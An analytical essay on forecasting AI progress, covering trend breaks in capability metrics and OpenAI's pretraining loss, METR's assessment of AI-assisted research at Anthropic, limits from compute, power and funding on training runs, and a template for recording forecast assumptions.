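In an earlier fit, Epoch AI estimated that the ECI rose 90% faster after a break in April 2024, and that the time horizon grew 40% faster after a break in October 2024. April 2024 is too early for o1 to explain the ECI's break, although the date of a break is usually uncertain by several months. One participant in the LessWrong thread suggested that reinforcement learning had already improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's coding in summer 2024.

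The agreement between metrics is also weaker evidence than it seems. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people design benchmarks in response to the models of the day, so a shared measurement artifact may explain the 2024 acceleration in both the ECI and the time horizon. The three accelerating metrics also concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can verify answers and reinforcement learning works best. WeirdML could have served as a check, but it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably.

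Still, suspicions based on very few models sometimes turn out to be right. METR's original report noted, based on six data points, that progress might have sped up in 2024. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the January 2026 update supported the faster pace with more models.

### OpenAI's pretraining losses

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss. The loss is log-perplexity, the average penalty per token for poor prediction, measured on code from OpenAI's codebase that the company keeps out of training. OpenAI reports losses of roughly 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing major mathematical results in 2026. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, GPT-4 gave the correct next token a probability of about 40% (as a geometric mean), and the newest of the three models gave it about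 47%.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two line segments to these losses. Loss fell by 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by 0.156 per year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Constant growth in compute would normally make loss fall more and more slowly, so any acceleration needs explaining.

The steep segment is based on only seven models at most, spread over about nine months. OpenAI published losses for 13 models, but at least six of them (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5.2) came out before 2026. Cotra and colleagues left an unreleased internal model out of the fit, which was sensible because it had no release date to compare with the others.

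The factor of seven is less robust than the acceleration. Most of the fall in loss before 2026 came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the roughly two years from GPT-4 to o3, the loss fell by at most 0.013, or 0.006 per year, and the acceleration relative to that pace would be more than twentyfold. A ratio becomes unstable when the earlier slope is close to zero, so a forecaster should quote both slopes and use their difference.

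A joined fit could also hide a jump. By the formula above, a single drop of about 0.07 in February 2026, followed by the old pace, would have produced nearly the same slope. The individual losses suggest several steps rather than one. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi notes that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, whose loss was 0.876. Microsoft later measured 0.819 for its MAI-2 on OpenAI's test and put that in the same range as GPT-5.6 Sol. The model at 0.76 came after that. So the fall continued through 2026, but three steps in one year are weak evidence for the pace of 2027.

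### What could have caused the faster fall

The bend may reflect OpenAI catching up on pretraining. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research arriving at once. Spud coincides with the bend, and GPT-6.2 came another five or six months later, enough time for a large training run or a few overlapping ones. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this explanation, but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat" and thinks METR should have included it.

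If gw is right, the average since GPT-4 is a better guide to the future than the steep segment. A fall in loss from 0.91 in March 2023 to 0.76 in November 2026 averages about 0.04 per year. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take under five months at the steep pace and about a year and a half at the average pace.

More compute could have produced much of the drop, but the amount needed depends on how much of the loss is unavoidable, which nobody knows. Suppose, for illustration, that the rest of the loss falls in proportion to compute to the power −0.15. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would then take about 7 times the compute if the unavoidable part is 0.3, 21 times if it is 0.5 and 80 times if it is 0.6. With training compute growing 5x per year, a two-year backlog would provide 25 times the compute. Compute alone could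 therefore explain the drop if the unavoidable part is 0.3 or 0.5, but not if it is 0.6.

AI-assisted research would matter most for a forecast because it could keep raising the pace. OpenAI attributes the 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute and less to automation, though it says AI has already made meaningful design contributions to the most recent models. The attribution is credible partly because Pachocki warns in the post that AI could soon bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining, and a larger role for automation in 2026 would have strengthened that warning.

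Measurement effects are a weaker explanation. Loss per token depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shared a tokenizer, GPT-4o used a newer one, and thezvi reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change. If the newer tokenizer cut the same code into 3% fewer tokens, each token would carry more information and the loss would rise by about 0.027, more than a year of progress at the old pace. That could make the trend before 2026 look flatter than it was, but it couldn't create a bend in February 2026, almost two years after the switch.

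Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has also worried that the shape of the graph is an artifact, and OpenAI concedes that the test set is small. Microsoft measured a similar loss with the same test and tokenizer, which is some evidence against an error peculiar to OpenAI's models. But this particular code could still exaggerate progress. Microsoft suggests reporting bits per byte, which would allow comparisons across tokenizers.

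OpenAI's and gw's accounts largely agree and are the best explanation so far. Cotra and colleagues say more data would help. Knowing each model's training compute and completion date would show how much of the fall came from larger runs. Training small models with each year's methods on equal compute would measure algorithmic progress directly. If those small-scale gains kept growing faster after the backlog cleared, the case for AI-assisted research would be much stronger.

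### Anthropic's pace in 2026

METR had much better data for its study of Anthropic, but the public can see little of it. Over about 11 weeks, METR examined scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and internal surveys. It also interviewed about 15 staff. Anthropic could redact anything before publication and, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

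thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's finding that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have gained points on the company's version of the ECI at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgment has a similar central estimate but a wider range, because it also allows for errors that the fit doesn't measure. METR estimates that progress on well-specified tasks has been about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, and says that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team.

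The new pace is about 29 points per year on METR's graph, which is about 1.9 times the old pace of about 15. At the old pace, a gain of 30 points takes two years. It takes about 18 months at 1.3 times that pace, a year at 1.9 times, and eight months at 3 times.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the current speedup to Anthropic's use of AI in research, with significant uncertainty, and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. The attribution relies heavily on redacted evidence. Staff reports can't replace that evidence because self-reported productivity is a poor guide to the size of the effect. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be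 without AI, but capabilities were improving only about twice as fast as before.

Sam McCandlish of Anthropic replied that many of METR's conclusions matched McCandlish's own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the statement, in which McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defends them, arguing that the details could help other developers go faster.

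*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI's data should lower confidence in METR's conclusion. Researchers at OpenAI used about ten times as many tokens as in July and changed far more lines of code, but the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. If AI assistance had doubled the pace at Anthropic, it should also have had a large effect at OpenAI, which has similar models. This doubt about the cause is reasonable, but it is modest because researchers short of computing power might use AI to choose better experiments without running more of them.

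### A jump, a bend or both

The Anthropic estimate also depends on which models are included in the fit and whether the fit allows for a jump. thezvi concedes that public models alone could support the view that capabilities jumped once with Mythos, Anthropic's largest model family, and progress otherwise continued at the same pace. Adding the newer internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9 times.

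dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways. A jump at Mythos plus a faster pace afterwards fitted the data quite well, with the new slope at 1.63 times the old one. Delaying the change by ten weeks, to give researchers time to benefit from the new model, made it 1.69 times. Without the Mythos models, the recent trend was steeper, at 34.8 points per year, while the Mythos models alone gained 27 to 29. Those two lines would soon cross, so at least one of the slopes has to change. dprkay's tentative conclusion is that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached double only recently. The error bars are large enough that dprkay also takes seriously the possibility that the pattern is noise.

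A temporary gain can look like a lasting change of pace until it ends. A commenter on *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argued that an earlier acceleration in METR's data was temporary in this way. Developers had been rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers until it used about as much compute as pretraining, after which that source of extra growth would be gone. The commenter estimated that the whole episode would move the long-term trend forward by less than a year.

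The same could have happened at Anthropic, only later. If stronger reinforcement learning added a one-time gain of 15 points over twelve months, it would double a pace of 15 points per year during that time. The old pace would then return, and Anthropic would remain a year ahead of its former trend. A forecast that extended the doubled pace for three more years would end up 45 points too high.

There are two reasons to doubt that this is the full explanation. METR examined compute separately for different parts of training and still ruled out faster compute growth as the cause. Anthropic's pretraining loss also fell between early 2025 and late 2026, and reinforcement learning doesn't lower that loss. But better training environments could produce a one-time gain without extra compute, and the public data can't rule that out. A forecaster who uses the Anthropic data should therefore give some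 weight to a return to the old pace.

### The metric can decide the answer

The break dates differ so much between metrics that "AI sped up in 2024" and "AI sped up in 2026" can both be correct.

| Series | Break | Pace after the break |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, best model | April 2024 | 1.9 times as fast |
| METR time horizon | October 2024 | 1.4 times as fast |
| Anthropic's version of the ECI | October 2025 | 1.9 times as fast |
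| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | 7.1 times as fast |
| WeirdML V2 index | None found | Unchanged |

OpenAI's loss was almost flat during 2024 and 2025, while benchmark scores were rising faster. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference, as in Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o and o3, which score 127 and 149 at nearly the same loss. IT之家 reports the same pattern at Anthropic, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet score 130, 133 and 140 at almost the same loss. A forecaster would have needed benchmarks to notice the acceleration of 2024 and loss to tell whether the gains of 2026 came from better base models.

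Naam finds that the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents complete inside the company with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. A forecast of research automation should give this series more weight than its short record would otherwise justify, because it measures the work being forecast.

### A procedure for declaring a break

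1. Choose the metric, the models and the dating rule before fitting anything. Date every model by its release or every model by the end of its training. In a one-year segment, dating only the newest models two months earlier can raise the slope by about 20%.
2. Fit a straight line, a jump, a bend, and a jump with a bend. Compare them with the BIC and by how well each predicts models outside the fit.
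3. Remove each model in turn and refit. If the break disappears when one model is gone, call it suspected and wait for more data.
4. Count separate pretraining runs after the break, not product names, and check how much time they cover. Six months is usually too short to detect even a doubling.
5. Repeat the test on a metric with different weaknesses, such as loss alongside benchmark scores.
6. List the possible causes and ask which of them can continue. For a one-time gain, raise the starting level and keep the old growth rate.
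7. Until the cause is clear, forecast with both rates and name the observation that would decide between them. From a loss of 0.76 in November 2026, OpenAI's steep segment gives 0.68 six months later, while the average pace since GPT-4 gives 0.74.

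## Giving reasons for a trend to slow down or speed up

A modeller who expects growth to differ from the fitted trend should name a mechanism, estimate how much it changes growth, and say when it begins to matter. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that growth in compute, investment and energy can continue to 2030. It lists the most credible causes of a change in this growth: investor sentiment or tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of much AI research.

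Many arguments that a trend will change give only a mechanism. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) attributes recent growth to untapped potential, such as factories that already made close to 100 million graphics chips a year. That potential will run out, which is a sound reason to expect slower growth. But the article predicts only that some of these sources of growth will fade eventually, so a modeller can't tell which year's rate to lower. Its estimate that world AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022 is also doubtful, because Epoch AI's growth rate of 3.3x per year compounds to less than two hundredfold.

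Epoch AI's 2025 argument about lead times has all three parts. Renting chips takes almost no time, buying them takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch estimated that every tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds about a year between planning and deployment. OpenAI then had more than $15 billion of compute, growing 2.2x per year, and at that rate would have reached $1 trillion around 2030. Epoch estimated that longer lead times would delay this to about 2035. The slowdown is not yet visible in OpenAI's compute spending, which Epoch still finds is growing 3x per year.

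### The longest useful training run

The length of a training run is easier to bound than the number or speed of its chips. A longer run performs more operations, but for a given release date it has to start earlier, with worse chips and methods. The effective compute of a run that lasts L years is then proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

where g is the yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency and hardware price-performance together, in natural logarithms. This is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI uses 3x per year for algorithms and 1.35x for hardware, so g is 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40. The best length is 8.6 months, with an interval from 6.1 to 14.2.

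Training times for frontier language models have grown about 1.4x per year since 2020, and at that rate they would reach this limit around May 2027 (August 2025 to September 2029). If training compute grows 5x per year and longer runs contribute 1.4x of that, growth would fall to 3.6x per year once runs stop getting longer. By the end of 2030, the largest run would use 3.4 times less compute than the trend implies. Epoch points out that developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster.

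The limit on training run length depends on the forecaster's assumption about algorithmic progress. If algorithmic progress is 6x per year, the best length is only 5.7 months, which training runs would have reached in early 2026 on the historical trend. A forecast that assumes both 6x algorithmic progress and ever longer runs is therefore inconsistent.

### Chips, power and money

A shortage of chips may already have held back GPT-5. Transformer reports Josh You's estimate that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. To continue the GPT series' hundredfold increases in training compute, GPT-5 would have needed a run of 10^27 FLOP. Josh You estimated that this would take 200,000 chips or more, probably around half of OpenAI's total, for three months. OpenAI also needed those chips for customers and experiments, and it made GPT-5's pretraining run smaller than GPT-4.5's. A forecaster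 who compared the trend with OpenAI's stock of chips could have anticipated that GPT-5 would fall short of the trend.

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* made that comparison for the whole decade in 2024. For each resource it estimated the largest run that supplies would allow by 2030:

| Limit | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 10^28 to 3×10^29 |
| Power, several regions | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 |
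| Chips | 10^29 to 5×10^30 |
| Data, including images and video | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 |
| Latency (the minimum time for each training step) | 3×10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch concluded that a run of 2×10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible. Growth of 4x per year from the largest runs of 2024 gives the same figure, so the analysis gave no reason to depart from the trend.

Epoch expected power to run short first. A run of that size would use about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 3.1's. Epoch expected chips to become 4x as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that, and runs to last 3x as long, so power demand would rise about 200-fold, from 27 megawatts to roughly 6 gigawatts. It projected a supply of 30 gigawatts for AI in US data centres. If the largest company had a third of that and put 80% of its share into one run, the run would have about 8 gigawatts.

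When several limits together set a ceiling, the ceiling also depends on how correlated they are. Suppose that each of four limits has an 80% chance of allowing a given run. The chance that all four allow it is only 41% if they are independent, but 80% if they are perfectly correlated. Epoch assumed some correlation, for example between growth in power and growth in chip production, because large investments in one usually come with investments in the other.

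According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s in January 2026 and needed over 10 gigawatts. If that stock grows 2.5x per year, the recent growth rate Epoch AI finds for new capacity, it would reach roughly 590 million H100 equivalents in January 2030.

In the table below, one developer has a fifth of those chips, or a third of Epoch's 30 gigawatts, for an 8.6-month run at 4×10^14 operations per second per chip. Energy efficiency improves 1.28x per year, as in the 2024 analysis. Epoch AI later found that AI power demand splits roughly equally between training, experiments and inference, so the table includes a run that uses a third of the developer's resources as well as one that uses 80%.

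| Run ending in September 2030 | FLOP | Growth per year since Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip limit, 80% on one run | 8.5×10^29 | 4.2x |
| Chip limit, a third on one run | 3.5×10^29 | 3.5x |
| Power limit, 80% on one run | 2.9×10^29 | 3.4x |
| Power limit, a third on one run | 1.2×10^29 | 2.9x |
| Trend at 4x | 6.7×10^29 | 4x |
| Trend at 5x | 2.1×10^30 | 5x |

Growth of 5x per year exceeds all four limits, and would still exceed them if 8-bit training doubled each limit. Growth of 4x is harder to rule out. The power projection may be too low, because Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put worldwide demand at tens of gigawatts by July 2026. If the US accounts for half of that demand, it already uses at least a third of what Epoch projected for 2030.

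Planned data centres help date the slowdown. The largest on Epoch AI's list is Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100 equivalents in January 2028. An 8.6-month training run there would use about 3.3×10^28 FLOP by September 2028, compared with 4.2×10^28 on a 4x trend and 8.5×10^28 on a 5x trend. A developer that trains at a single site would therefore fall behind both trends in 2028, unless someone builds a larger site or 8-bit training closes part of the gap.

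Funding may limit growth before chip supply does. Epoch AI reports on its data centre page that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, after which further growth depends more on reserves, borrowing and investors. If the total computing power of chips sold grows 2.5x per year and the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.49x per year, spending has to grow 1.7x per year. Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion. If spending starts at $1 trillion a year and grows 1.7x per year, it would reach about $8 trillion in 2030, or 13% of what the world's workers earn.

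These constraints limit the size of the largest training run, but they may not limit capability. Most of the Claude models of 2026 were trained with under 10^26 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the lowest limit in the table for 2030. A forecaster who lowers a capability trend because compute growth will slow needs a model that connects the two.

### From slower compute to slower capability

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer such a model for METR's time horizon. They assume that the horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is training compute C times algorithmic efficiency A. In growth rates (natural logarithms per year),

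growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%.

For algorithms they use a standard equation from the economics of research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute that developers use for experiments. The exponent λ determines how much additional experiments help, and β determines how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That ratio stays constant only if λ times the growth rate of E equals β times the growth rate of A, and Whitfill and colleagues calculate that algorithmic progress reaches this balance within months. Algorithmic efficiency therefore grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute.

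If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the two equations combine into

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

From 2018 to 2025, both OpenAI's compute and the time horizon grew at roughly constant rates, which implies γ was constant too. Horizon growth is then proportional to compute growth. If compute growth drops from 4x to 2x per year, its logarithm halves, and the horizon's doubling time goes from 7 months to 14.

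To test whether γ is constant, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A single slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation in log horizon, and 95% after correcting for how efficiently each model used its compute. They don't consider this decisive, because the comparison covers only two families and the trend bends down slightly at the high end.

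The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI then completes tasks that take people a month with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and with 80% reliability seven years later than the trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because they are more doublings away when the slowdown starts. If the doubling time rose from 7 to 21 months, for example, a milestone two doublings away would arrive 28 months late, and one six doublings away 84 months late.

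Other assumptions change the delays. With human researchers added as an input, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Letting γ fall as compute rises, as the bend in the data suggests, raised the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven.

The model is much more sensitive to the assumption that algorithmic progress depends on compute. Without it, λ/β drops out and algorithms keep improving at their own pace. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and algorithmic progress at about 3.5x per year, which gives these doubling times for the horizon:

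| Compute growth | Progress depends on compute | Progress independent of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 4x per year | 6.9 months | 6.9 months |
| 2x per year | 13.8 months | 9.4 months |
| None | Horizon growth fades out | 14.5 months |

The two versions fit past data equally well. If algorithms improve independently of compute growth, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about a quarter, and most of the calculated delay disappears.

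Anthropic's small training runs don't refute the dependence, because the model uses all research compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu (2025) addressed the dependence more directly in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They tried to estimate from variation in relative prices whether extra researchers, human or artificial, can make up for missing experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. The pace at Anthropic doubled, and METR ruled out faster compute growth as the cause, which is evidence against strict proportionality. A forecaster can reasonably use the two columns as a range.

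### When AI-assisted research sustains itself

The argument for acceleration uses the same research equation, with a broader input. Let R be total research effort, including human researchers, AI researchers and experiments:

growth rate of A ∝ R^λ / A^β

If effort stays constant, progress slows as A rises. But better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Suppose effort rises in proportion to A^s. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λs − β), and it increases over time if

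(λ/β) × s > 1

Here λ/β is the return to research. If A and R have both grown at steady rates, λ/β equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. The other factor, s, is the percentage by which research effort rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. Full automation of research therefore doesn't guarantee acceleration, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than AI increases research effort.

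Cunningham and colleagues give rough numbers for this condition. They assume algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each grown 3x per year, so the return to research is 1. Capability rises by about 6.5 ECI points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of effective compute. Acceleration is then self-sustaining if one more ECI point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

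They estimate the actual figure at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when studies showed no clear benefit from AI in engineering. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude made them 4x as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the 4x is very likely an overestimate. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* cites an outside estimate of 1.6x, which would be only 3% per point.

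Labour productivity also overstates research effort. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6x engineering speedup produces an overall speedup of 1.15x to 1.2x. The overall figure is lower because engineering is only part of research labour, experiments also need compute, and algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress.

These figures suggest that AI-assisted research was not yet self-sustaining over that period, though it can speed up progress even when it isn't self-sustaining. The 9% is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing, so the latest models could be above 15%. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) describes the calibration as a very loose first draft and says that an extended and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

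An acceleration may also end early. Suppose training consists of two processes that each take half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times as efficient cuts total compute to 0.505 of its original level, a gain of just under 2x, and the other process then limits further gains. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify, as in making inference more efficient, and less in designing new architectures. A modeller who expects a spurt should raise the growth rate and also cap the total gain.

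### Limits on working in parallel

Automation could multiply the number of AI researchers very quickly, and the research equation assumes that each doubling speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many researchers there already are. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this assumption implausible. No number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements in sequence. Similarly, some steps in an AI training run must wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid duplicating work and learn from one another's results.

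Trammell therefore limits effective research effort to whichever is scarcer, the researchers themselves or the technology for dividing and combining their work. If that technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the usual explosion follows. If it improves faster than the technological frontier but more slowly than research inputs, the explosion still happens but is slower. In the least favourable case, automation raises the growth rate once, and progress then continues at a steady exponential pace.

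Past growth rates can't show which case applies, because researchers have usually been scarcer than the ability to coordinate them. This weakens the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, who estimated the return to research from a period when effort grew about 3x per year. That return may not hold if effort grows a hundredfold. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time to see when extra agents stop helping. AI agents could be much easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs directly. Trammell still expects automation to produce a technological explosion, and mainly disputes how confidently anyone can predict when it will happen.

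### Counting the same cause twice

A fitted trend already includes the effects of shortages and feedback from the period it covers, so a modeller should adjust only for what will change. The lead-time argument may therefore count the same delay twice. At 2.2x per year, OpenAI's compute took 2.9 years to grow tenfold, and in Epoch's table lead times rise from almost nothing to two or three years by the time a laboratory reaches OpenAI's size. If longer lead times already added one of those 2.9 years, the trend needs no further adjustment and still reaches $1 trillion around 2030. Epoch's date of 2035 holds only if lead times begin to delay growth more than they did before.

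When several limits apply to the same quantity, the lowest one determines how fast it can grow. In the table for 2030, chips allow growth of 4.2x per year and power allows 3.4x when a developer puts 80% of its resources into one run, so the limit is 3.4x. Reducing a 5x trend by both proportions would give 2.9x and count part of the shortfall twice.

A forecast should adjust for AI-assisted research by the change in the speedup, not the whole speedup. Suppose AI made algorithmic research 1.2x as fast during the observation window, and a forecaster expects 1.5x in future. The logarithm of the measured annual growth factor should then be multiplied by 1.5/1.2, or 1.25, so measured progress of 6x per year becomes 9.4x. Multiplying by the full 1.5 would count the earlier speedup twice and give 14.7x. A forecast that starts from Anthropic's pace since October 2025 already includes most of the recent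 speedup.

A jump in compute can also look like faster research. Todd notes that Anthropic's Mythos model costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests an unusually large increase in training compute. A forecaster who attributes the model's whole capability gain to better research and then adds compute growth separately counts the compute increase twice.

To catch such errors, a modeller can check whether the parameters reproduce the growth already observed. The parameters used by Cunningham and colleagues nearly reproduce it. Compute growth of 4.5x per year adds 9.8 ECI points, and algorithmic progress of 3x adds 7.1. The total of about 17 points per year is close to the roughly 15 that METR measured at Anthropic before October 2025.

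Replacing their 3x with the 6x of Ho, Denain and colleagues would raise the return to research from 1 to 1.6 and lower the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration from 15% to 9.4% per point, close to the 9% estimate. But at 6.5 points per unit of log compute, this would imply progress of 21 points per year, well above the measured pace. Lowering the 6.5 to about 4.6 brings progress back to 15 points per year and raises the threshold to 13%.

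## Writing the assumption down so that others can check it

A forecaster who replaces a measured trend of 5x per year with an expected 3.5x has combined a measurement with a judgement. Readers who see only "3.5x" can't separate the two, so they don't know which one to question or what to change when new evidence arrives. A written record of only about fifteen entries for each rate fixes this.

### What a complete record contains

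The first entry is the exact quantity and its unit, because "training compute" can be counted in different ways. In *Estimation*, part of the guide to its model database, Epoch AI counts a combined multiplication and addition as two operations, makes no adjustment for number formats, and records fine-tuning in a separate column. A long stretch of reinforcement learning can therefore count as either training or fine-tuning, depending on how the developer describes it.

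Unit errors can be enormous. Longterm Wiki's *AI Trends & Metrics Dashboard* includes a saved copy of Epoch's trends page in which training compute grows 100,000x per year and computing power per dollar grows 23.4x. These figures equal 10^5 and 10^1.37, so some step in displaying or saving the page apparently treated growth factors of 5x and 1.37x as orders of magnitude.

The data version matters because databases change. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that Epoch redefined its confidence labels in June 2024 and clarified its criterion for frontier models in May 2025. One undated Epoch summary still lists a site with the power of 700,000 H100 chips as the largest known data centre, while Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, lists one with the power of 1.5 million. At growth of 3.5x per year, a forecaster who started from the smaller figure would date every milestone about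 seven months too late. Epoch's analysis of Chinese models is a good example because it identifies its data snapshot, 7 January 2025, and records that 11 compute figures came from benchmark scores.

The inclusion rule and observation window determine which models the rate describes. The window should end at the last model in the data, which can be much earlier than the date on the page. Epoch's November 2026 dashboard reports that the compute trend among the top five language models has risen by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020. At 5x per year, that increase takes 5.7 years, so the data probably stop around September 2025.

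The record should name the estimator, because a single line and a line with a break can give very different recent rates. It should also state the interval's coverage level (80% or 90%, say) and what the interval covers. Any adjustment by judgement should have a separate entry naming the person who made it, so that critics know whom to ask. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI recommended "4-5x/year" as a summary of several fits. That range is a judgement about which fits to trust, but a reader could easily mistake it for a confidence interval.

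The remaining entries connect the rate to the forecast. The projection period limits how far anyone should extend the rate, and the correlation with other parameters affects the width of the final range. A reviewer with little time can use the effect on the result to decide which assumptions to check first. The forecaster should also record in advance what evidence would trigger a revision, because they will be less tempted to explain it away before it arrives.

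### A record for frontier training compute

Here is a complete record for a forecast of the largest language-model training run in July 2029.

| Entry | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity and unit | Yearly growth factor of training compute, in FLOP as Epoch AI counts them | Chosen |
| Data version | Epoch AI's trends page of 5 November 2026 | Chosen |
| Inclusion rule | Language models among the five largest by training compute at publication | Chosen |
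| Observation window | 2020 to about September 2025 | End date inferred |
| Estimator | Exponential trend: a straight line through log compute by date | Chosen |
| Past growth | 5x per year, 90% interval 4x to 6x | Measured |
| Starting value | 5×10^26 FLOP (Grok 4, July 2025) | Measured, by outside estimate |
| Projected growth | 3.5x per year, 80% interval 2.5x to 5x | Judged |
| Reason for the adjustment | Runs approach their longest useful length around 2027; chips and power allow roughly 3x to 4x per year to 2030 | Judged, from supply estimates |
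| Responsible people | Name of the forecaster, name of an independent checker, 5 December 2026 | Fact |
| Projection period | July 2025 to July 2029 | Chosen |
| Correlation | About 0.5 with algorithmic progress, because experiments need compute | Judged |
| Effect on the result | 7.5×10^28 FLOP in July 2029 (2×10^28 to 3×10^29) | Calculated |
| Revise if | A run exceeds 1.25×10^28 FLOP before July 2027, or developers delay the largest planned sites by more than six months | Judged |
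| Expiry date | 1 July 2027 | Chosen |

Only the past growth rate and the starting value are measurements. The 3.5x is a judgment, and the forecast depends on it at least as much as on the measurements. Without that adjustment, the same record would give 3.1×10^29 FLOP, about four times the forecast.

The projection starts in July 2025, the date of the latest record run, but the forecaster is writing in December 2026, so seventeen months of the projection have passed without a public measurement. The downward trigger refers to construction sites because outsiders can see a delayed building but not an undisclosed training run.

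The upward trigger is calculated from the interval: growth of 5x per year for two years would take the largest run to 25 times Grok 4's compute, or 1.25×10^28 FLOP. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP doesn't trigger a revision, because this record covers the largest runs, not the most capable models.

### What existing standards catch and miss

When Epoch AI launched its trends dashboard, it put confidence intervals, uncertainty labels and links to the underlying papers beside the figures, so readers can see that a rate is uncertain and find out how Epoch estimated it. The labels are less useful than the intervals. For individual models, "Confident", "Likely" and "Speculative" mean that the 90% interval extends by a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in each direction. GPT-4 is labeled Speculative, so the interval around its estimate of 2.1×10^25 FLOP runs from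 7×10^23 to 6.5×10^26, and the top of that range is above Grok 4's compute. The label is also based on whichever of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size is most uncertain, but it doesn't show which one that is.

The December 2025 version of the dashboard labelled the training-compute trend Confident and the algorithmic-progress trend Likely. These labels must have a different meaning there, because a factor of 3 around 5x per year would span 1.7x to 15x. Neither the labels nor the intervals account for possible changes after the data end.

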